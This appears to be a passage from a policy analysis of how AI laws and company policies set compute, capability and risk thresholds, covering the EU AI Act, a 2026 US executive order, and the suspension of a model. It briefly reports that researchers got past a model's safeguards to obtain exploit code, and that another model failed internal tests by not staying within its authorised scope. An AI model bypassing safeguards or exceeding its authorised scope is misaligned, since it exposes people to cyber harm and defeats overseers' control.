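The third cause of ageing is compute that developers and users spend after training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. For example, if a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and a program can check each answer, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success, with no increase in training compute.

In a second paper, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that neither the EU law nor the revoked US order imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be well below every line in the table of laws.

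Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not easily fix this, because that amount depends on how many customers the model has. A popular translation service could exceed a tool that a few criminals use for attacks. A limit on the compute for each task would track the danger more closely, but the developer can't enforce it after releasing the weights. But Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large computing clusters, which governments might already be monitoring.

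### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute lines want to use compute as a first filter to decide whose models need a closer look, and don't claim that it measures risk. Ansari accepts this role and calls the thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Pistillo and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, want to combine the thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release.

In this role, the weak link between compute and risk is less of a problem. Suppose there are 200 models, five of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $2 million. Testing all of them would cost $400 million. A compute line that selects 40 models, including four of the dangerous ones, reduces the cost to $80 million. The tests then clear the 36 harmless models, so selecting them by mistake was fairly cheap. (These numbers are invented.)

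The fifth dangerous model is more serious because it is never tested. If better training methods bring a second dangerous model below the line, the filter misses two instead of one, while the cost of testing hardly falls. A filter's quality therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models it misses.

The critics reply that the laws use compute for more than filtering. In the EU, the provider of a model above the line has all the duties of the tier until it wins an exception. Maldonado calls this a compliance tax on developers whose models are nowhere near catastrophic. Hooker, in work that Ansari summarises, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily increasing. If so, models below the line aren't reliably safer, and a compute filter could miss many dangerous ones.

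The strength of this reply depends on the rest of the law, because a filter needs an easy way to exempt harmless models and a practical way to add dangerous ones. EU law formally provides both, through rebuttal and designation. But it treats successful rebuttals as exceptions, which will be harder to sustain if dozens of ordinary models cross the threshold. Designation works only if the Commission hears about a dangerous small model in time. California's definition of a frontier model includes neither mechanism, so it depends on the compute threshold alone. Wrongly including a model does less harm there, since the main duties are to publish and report, but missing a dangerous model is no less harmful.

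### Moving the line

Legislators can write a formula for the compute threshold into the law, order regular reviews or let an agency change the number. In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act. California requires only a yearly reassessment, according to Maldonado, who would rather have a federal agency write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

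An agency with the power to change a compute threshold can act quickly, but it can also easily let the threshold go out of date. Ansari describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and add periodic reviews. If frontier compute keeps doubling every six months, this tenfold increase would keep pace for only about 20 months, so the review schedule may matter more than the new number.

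Ansari notes that the Act contains no automatic formula for setting the line. Such a formula could set it at, for example, a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model on the market, but one company's huge training run would then raise the line for everyone else, and that company might keep its compute figure secret. More capable models would also fall below the line each year, because the formula never lowers it when methods improve.

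Another option is to add a threshold instead of moving the existing one. The Commission has mentioned that it could add thresholds. It could keep requiring notification at 10^25 FLOP, so that it still hears about models of that size, and apply the expensive duties only above a higher threshold. The lower threshold would still need to come down as methods improve. Whichever method a government chooses, it should announce changes early enough for developers to plan, because large training runs take a lot of preparation.

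In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher EU compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision. The Commission was due to brief member states on its plans that September.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The same internal list gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still use the criteria already in the Act, but delaying the new rules weakens the main protection against dangerous models below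 the threshold.

In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amending law that took effect in July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models. The 27 July 2026 version of the official text still gives 10^25 FLOP, and by late 2026 there was no sign of a published proposal to change it.

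## Drawing the lines by tested capability

A capability threshold doesn't go out of date when developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, and a huge model without dangerous abilities stays below it. But someone has to design a convincing test, and the test can only be run once a model exists.

### Turning a dangerous ability into a duty

Suppose a regulator is worried about models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. (The numbers here are invented.) The regulator chooses a test of 20 attempts on a simulated network and decides that a model is dangerous if it would succeed at least half the time. The regulator then has to set a trigger, the number of successes at which a duty applies.

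A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% has a 41% chance of scoring below ten in 20 attempts, so a trigger of ten successes would often miss it. To get the chance of a miss under 5%, the regulator has to lower the trigger to six. This margin allows for random error, and more attempts would shrink it. With 100 attempts, the trigger could be 42 successes.

The regulator also needs a margin for weak testing, and running more test attempts won't reduce it. Real attackers may have better software and more patience than the testers. If they succeed twice as often, a model that succeeds in 25% of test attempts is already dangerous, and the regulator has to lower the trigger to two successes in 20.

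| What the margin covers | Trigger in 20 attempts | Chance of missing a model exactly at the danger level | Chance of catching a model that succeeds in 10% of test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 41% | Almost 0% |
| Random error | 6 | 2% | 1% |
| Random error and weak testing | 2 | 2% | 61% |

With both margins, the duty would usually cover a model that succeeds in 10% of test attempts, although by assumption it would succeed in only 20% of real attacks.

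The regulator still has to decide who judges the test results and what follows from them. The judge could be the developer, an outside laboratory or a government agency, and the consequence could be a required safeguard or a ban on release. A wide safety margin is easier to defend if the consequence is a safeguard, because a mistake then costs the developer money but doesn't keep a harmless model off the market.

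### How OpenAI and Anthropic applied their levels in 2026

OpenAI judges its own models under a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

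OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that this model was still below Critical because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

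On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). When uncertainty is enough to trigger restrictions, the developer has to show that a model lacks a capability to avoid them. If a model fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

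Under a "cannot rule out" standard, careless testing leads to stricter duties, so developers have a reason to test thoroughly. But no amount of testing can rule out everything. A law that used this standard without specifying how much evidence is enough would cover either every strong model or whichever ones a judge chose.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI explained the decision that month in *Path to Astra*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's highest level therefore led to restricted access rather than a ban. Restricting access can be enough if the safeguards work and nobody steals the model, but a capability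 test doesn't measure how well the safeguards work or how well the model is protected from theft.

OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A capability test measures whether a model can do something like break into a network, while an alignment test measures whether it does so without being asked. A law with only capability thresholds would have treated the two Astra models alike if they were equally capable, although OpenAI released one and held back the other.

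A voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies partly addresses this gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under milestones agreed in December, the companies will monitor their models' alignment so that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

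Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a group can get a lot of help from a model without being able to make a new kind of weapon. But no test score separates significant help from the kind that crosses CB-2, and Anthropic, which made the decision, had a commercial interest in the answer.

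A company can also change the consequence of crossing a threshold. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for the change is that a lone pause holds back a careful developer without removing the danger. The case against it is that the consequence now depends on rivals' progress, which no test of the model measures. The commitment is weakest when several companies are approaching the threshold together, because none of them has a significant lead. A law could bind all the companies in its jurisdiction.

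### Executive Order 14409

The US government has started to set its own capability threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The process doesn't cover loss of control or help with biological weapons.

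The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

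The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe them simply as a review before release. The order doesn't limit how long a model can then stay with those partners before the public gets it, so a developer could meet the 30-day schedule and still not know its public launch date.

The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it in court if a review took too long. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

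### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the export control rules. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Harvard Law Review identifies the letter as an "is informed" requirement, which officials can impose on a single company. It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

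Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A licence requirement for foreigners thus in effect became a general ban. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and complains that it gave no specific details of the security concern. Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that none was required.

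Most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

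Whether Fable 5 crossed the threshold depends on what the threshold was. If it was whether anyone could get around the safeguards and obtain some cyber help, Fable 5 had crossed it. Anthropic argued that this standard would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers, because no company can prevent every such bypass. If the threshold was help beyond what people could already get elsewhere, Fable 5 had not crossed it, according to Anthropic's tests.

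A rule therefore has to specify whether regulators measure a model's ability by itself or how much it adds to what is already available. If they measure only the addition, danger can build up in small steps. If each new model is allowed to be 20% more dangerous than the last, the tenth will be about six times as dangerous as the starting point. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference model instead of the latest rival.

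A better safeguard ended the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

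Published accounts of these weeks conflict, but the order's text and the companies' own announcements settle most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for listed organisations, and OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
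| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The controls lasted 18 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives 19 days, which is right if the shutdown is counted until users got access back. The April model was Mythos Preview, but Mondaq gives that date to its successor, Mythos 5. Trump signed the order ten days before the letter, and the agencies didn't finish the review framework until August, though Mondaq places the framework at almost the same time as the suspension.

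Between 26 and 30 June, the version with fewer safeguards was available to approved organisations while the safer version was still off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter that allowed this, which exempted only the organisations on an attached list and Anthropic's foreign employees. This makes sense if the danger depends on who uses the model as well as what it can do. If the decision had depended only on a test of the model, the safer version would have become available first.

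### The limited release of GPT-5.6

At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial clearance to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

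The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits that reading but doesn't prove it. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, though it also objected to such a process becoming permanent. The government's request delayed the public launch even though OpenAI had judged the model to be below its own Critical level. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but mainly objects that an administration with a record of punishing its opponents can decide such cases in secret.

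### What a secret threshold does to planning and appeal

On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was complete. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but open-source developers largely had not, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

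There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secret questions also make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. But the government could publish what it tests for without publishing the questions. De Mooy points out that for decades the US government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

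De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. Even a public capability threshold can't make this fully predictable, but developers who know which abilities count can test early versions and plan for a delay. Under the secret framework, developers who haven't seen the draft can't do this. De Mooy instead proposes a public screen, based on compute or listed abilities, with classified tests only for the models it flags.

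Secrecy does more damage to appeals. To contest a result, a developer has to argue that the test was unsuitable, that the testers made a mistake, or that the score was below the threshold, and it can't argue any of these without seeing the test and the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors.

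The federation would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their staff already work in secure facilities, and they depend for money on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, rather than on developers. The centres could therefore catch a technical mistake, but they might not reassure a developer that suspected political motives.

De Mooy also proposes written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and automatic permission to release if the government misses its deadline. Automatic permission would protect developers from endless reviews, but it could also let a dangerous model through because the reviewers were short of staff. That is a real possibility, since the order provides no new funding. She would let the government continue a restriction after the deadline if it invoked a specific legal power and stated its grounds.

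No developer has yet tested any of this in court. Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than sue over the June letter. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue, claiming that its Canadian staff's loss of access harmed its business, according to Mondaq.

### Writing a deployment ban into law

New York's legislature tried to write the standard for a ban into law. The original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant, roughly, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting criminally on its own.

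This clause contained no capability threshold. Test results would have been evidence, but the developer would have had to judge the risk itself, and a court could later have disagreed. The clause was a standard in Kaplow's sense, so it could have covered a danger for which nobody had written a test. But a court judging the developer's decision after a disaster would have found it hard to ignore the outcome.

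The March 2026 amendments rebuilt the act around California's disclosure duties, which include no ban on deployment, and appear to have removed the clause. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that the act takes effect in January 2027. He also says that several bipartisan bills in Congress include powers to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None of these bills had become law by late 2026.

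The federal proposals differ in who has to convince whom. The original FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary block a model with only a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order. The MONITOR Act requires the developer to convince the government before release.

The Fable 5 case would probably have gone differently under each proposal. If Anthropic's tests were right that older models could match the Amazon technique, it would hardly have supported a finding of imminent catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. A judge hearing the case under Anthropic's draft could at least have asked to see the Amazon report and the comparison with other models. Under MONITOR, the argument would have taken place before launch, and customers wouldn't have lost a service they had started to rely on. But the technique may not have been known by then, so a system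 of approval before release would still need a power to act afterwards.

All three proposals would give the developer more to act on than the June letter did. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo to the Commerce Secretary, called the action a significant new use of export control powers, with consequences for the whole industry. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pair any power to restrict models with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

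### Late discoveries and changes after release

Capability tests can come too late. Anthropic says its partners and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government still learned of the contested technique within three days of release. A model can also develop a dangerous ability during training, and a thief or an employee could misuse the model before anyone runs the final tests.

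Testing at intervals during training reduces this problem, and compute is a convenient way to schedule the tests. If a developer tests a model each time its cumulative training compute doubles, a run that grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP needs three intermediate tests. If the tests detect a new ability, the developer finds it before using more than twice the compute at which it appeared. Early versions may perform badly because they haven't had finishing work, so the testers need a wider margin.

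Abilities added after release are harder to deal with. An approval should apply to a particular version with particular tools, and lapse when either changes substantially. Even then, a reviewer could approve several models separately and miss what they can do together. De Mooy expects reviews of individual models to face this problem eventually. Developers can't recall open weights, so before a model's weights are published, testers should remove its safeguards and train it further on the dangerous task.

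A regulator can't reopen every approval each time someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to draft a severity scale for such techniques, based on four criteria: how much further the technique takes a user than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic concedes that any such scoring will be imperfect. A technique that gives experts a lot of help after weeks of work could get the same total as one that gives anyone a little help immediately, so a law would need to specify how to combine the criteria.

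Some discretion will remain for models close to a threshold, whoever the judge is. A regulator can make that discretion less important by attaching different consequences to different triggers. In the invented test, it could require safeguards for a model that succeeds in at least two of 20 attempts, and forbid public release without its approval if the model succeeds in at least six. A model that succeeds in 10% of test attempts on average would then have only about a 1% chance of being held back. If attackers succeed twice as often as testers, a model exactly at the danger level would have a 38% chance of being held back and a 59% chance of being released with safeguards. The regulator would rely on those safeguards in most such cases, so it would have to test them as carefully as the model.

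## Setting duties by a risk estimate for each model

Two equally capable models can differ greatly in how much harm they are likely to do. Suppose one developer offers its model only to vetted hospitals, behind filters that block almost every harmful request, while another publishes its model's weights. Under a capability threshold, both developers have the same duties. A risk score estimates the harm from each model with its actual safeguards and users, so their duties can differ. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises company safety policies, because a company that measures only capability can't tell whether its safeguards are enough.

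A score also rewards improvements that would leave a model in the same tier. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describe a "risk budget", under which a developer may choose any mix of safeguards that brings the estimated risk down to an acceptable level. This gives developers a reason to invent cheaper safeguards. Regulators could instead require particular safeguards whatever they cost, which they think may be better while the science is young or if regulators don't trust developers to balance cost and risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which favours the budget. Protection against theft of the model's weights may be worth requiring under either approach.

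Estimates in dollars or deaths also let a regulator compare different dangers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that a company that sets capability thresholds separately for each danger may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from another.

In principle, regulators can use the same units to compare risks with benefits. Shipping regulators do this by asking how much benefit would justify one expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, using company revenues to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenues leave out much of the value of scientific advances. Caputo and colleagues want to count benefits eventually, but would focus on harm until both are easier to measure.

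### One scenario from actors to dollars

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyber risk. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each attempt succeeds and the damage per success. One model covers small criminal groups that extort money from small and medium-sized companies. Its baseline, without any help from AI, is 1 to 40 such groups (most likely 10), each making 75 to 500 attempts a year (most likely 200).

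These numbers took a lot of judgement. The team estimated the number of groups by starting from about 700 criminal affiliates and multiplying by a series of shares, some of them assumed. Three methods of estimating the attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the team chose 200 because it trusted the lowest figure most.

The next table adds two invented steps to turn this baseline into a risk score for an imaginary AI model. In this simplified example, the AI model raises an attack's chance of success but doesn't increase the number of criminals or how often they attack, although AI can change all four factors in the published risk models.

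| Step | Low end (5th percentile) | High end (95th percentile) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 1 | 40 | Murray and colleagues |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 500 | Murray and colleagues |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 0.5 percentage points | 5 percentage points | Invented |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $1 million | Invented |

Multiplying the low ends gives $37,500 of added harm a year, and multiplying the high ends gives $1 billion. If the four errors are independent and each step follows a lognormal distribution, the 90% range for the result is about $400,000 to $86 million. The median is $6.1 million, but the mean is $22 million because of the long upper tail.

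A full score would add up many such scenarios. Any scenario the analysts leave out counts as zero, so an incomplete list makes every model look safer than it is.

### Turning the range into a duty

Suppose the law requires each developer to reduce its model's added harm to $5 million a year. The duty then varies smoothly with the estimated harm, but it depends heavily on which estimate in the range the regulator uses.

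| Number taken from the range | Estimated harm per year | Reduction the developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $6.1 million | 18% |
| Mean | $22 million | 77% |
| 95th percentile | $86 million | 94% |

Using the median would require only a minor improvement from the developer, even though the expected harm is more than four times the limit. The mean is the better default, for the same reason as in the test for a ban. Using the 95th percentile is extra cautious, which is easier to defend for irreversible harm than for losses that insurers could cover.

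The developer could meet the duty with a filter that cuts the added chance of success by 80%, which would reduce the mean to $4.4 million. It could also vet its customers so that fewer criminal groups get access. In an example from the Oxford memo, another safeguard costs $500,000 and reduces the remaining risk by 10%. That safeguard would prevent $2.2 million of expected harm a year if the developer added it first, but only $440,000 if the filter were already in place. A score can show when another safeguard is no longer worth its cost.

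A duty based on the mean can be too low if analysts are overconfident. If they made every interval half as wide on a logarithmic scale, without moving its centre, the mean would fall from $22 million to $8.4 million and the required reduction from 77% to 41%.

Something similar happened in the nine cyber models. Murray and colleagues had a language model play five kinds of security expert, because collecting thousands of human estimates would have taken too long. In two scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving much narrower intervals than those in the baseline. A law based on risk scores would therefore need rules on interval width, such as a minimum for any step that nobody has measured.

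Evidence can also narrow a range legitimately. The mean would fall to about $12 million if a police study found six or seven groups, and rise to about $37 million if it found 20. A developer that pays for such studies will want to submit only the reassuring ones, so the law should make it register each study before the results are known.

### Whether the number should decide

A *risk threshold* is a limit on estimated risk. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

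Their procedure works backwards through the scenario above. The company first decides how much harm is acceptable, then builds a risk model of how the harm could come about, and then finds the level of AI ability at which the estimate would exceed the limit. In the example, the mean reaches $5 million when the AI raises the chance of success by about half a percentage point on average. The company would then look for a test result that corresponds to that much help, and require safeguards for any model that achieves it.

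Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are still too unreliable. If a risk threshold is crossed, the company could have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests with outsiders involved. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax based on the estimates, if it had good reasons to distrust them. As estimates improve, they could play a larger part.

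One argument for risk thresholds is that they stop a company from deciding after the fact that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Treating a threshold as only one consideration among several is a sensible response to bad estimates, but it leaves the company a lot of room to make excuses. Requiring the company to give the regulator written reasons whenever it overrides an estimate would preserve some of the benefit.

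A firm threshold also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the estimate to a separate assessor, so that nobody can easily adjust the steps to get the desired total. Regulators may also have to make their own estimates, because they have information that developers lack, such as intelligence on how many hostile groups there are and what they can do.

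The law also has to define which dangers a risk limit covers. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. In an AI law, the same limit would be much stricter if it covered all dangers together than if it covered cyberattacks alone.

Setting duties by a risk estimate also requires a baseline for measuring added harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines. Koessler and colleagues point out that if the baseline included the models competitors were expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

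The participants in the Oxford meeting were more hopeful about numerical risk estimates. Caputo and colleagues would sort AI systems by the likelihood and severity of harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and reassess them repeatedly from before training until after release. They would put borderline cases in the higher tier, using a safety buffer that grows with measurement error and the severity of the tier. The design combines a fine-grained measure of risk with only a few classes of duties, so it rewards small improvements less than duties tied directly to the estimate would.

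Even this proposal uses numerical estimates only for risks that can be calculated. For other risks, Caputo and colleagues would use a set of representative scenarios or, if that does not work, capability thresholds. They consider cybersecurity the best place to start, because incident reports already exist and small harms will probably appear before large ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate.

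### What the risk models of 2025 and 2026 can do

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to estimate how much AI would help in the extortion scenario. The experts agreed more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. Estimates of the added risk for the whole scenario could differ by more than a factor of ten.

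If a law scored models this way, replacing the human panel with the simulated one could therefore change a developer's duty more than any safeguard would. But the exercise does show that better data might help most on the number of attacks and the losses from them.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not rise, analysts know that something is wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Murray and colleagues concede that there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against.

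*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to turn verbal thresholds into numerical ones. A new test result changes the probability of one step and, through the links, the estimate of the whole risk. Experts still have to supply many of the probabilities. No method of calculation can settle when a risk becomes intolerable, and the paper notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for this.

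A cruder method may suit current knowledge better. Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihood and severity in ten broad levels that span orders of magnitude. Analysts who can't tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 3 in 1,000 may still agree that the risk is far above 1 in a million.

The EU already asks some providers for risk estimates through its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that providers of models with systemic risk who sign the Code must model and estimate those risks using "state of the art" methods, which the Code doesn't define. After a workshop with 22 experts, the researchers concluded that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Two signatories could therefore use different methods, get very different numbers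 for similar models and both claim to comply. That is tolerable while the estimates mainly help the Commission ask questions, but it would be a serious problem if a number determined whether a company could release its model.

### Why numerical limits work better for reactors and aircraft

In Britain, the risk that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The rule thus combines a ban above the upper limit with a duty that varies continuously between the two limits.

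In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure, because nobody can confirm it by watching one aircraft. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

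The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this approach for a complex plant. It broke a catastrophe down into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the method assumes that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They can't do this for a general-purpose AI model that people use in open-ended settings.

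The steps towards an AI catastrophe are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that helps an attacker with one step may help with the next. And attackers look for the weakest safeguard, whereas a worn valve fails regardless of the operator's other precautions.

Experience won't fill the gap soon. If 30 frontier models were each in use for a year without a catastrophe, the yearly risk per model could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Regulators would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the yearly risk was below the British limit of 1 in 10,000.

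Good data wouldn't settle how much risk to accept, either. Regulators with decades of experience accept levels of risk that differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

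### What happened when banks scored their own risks

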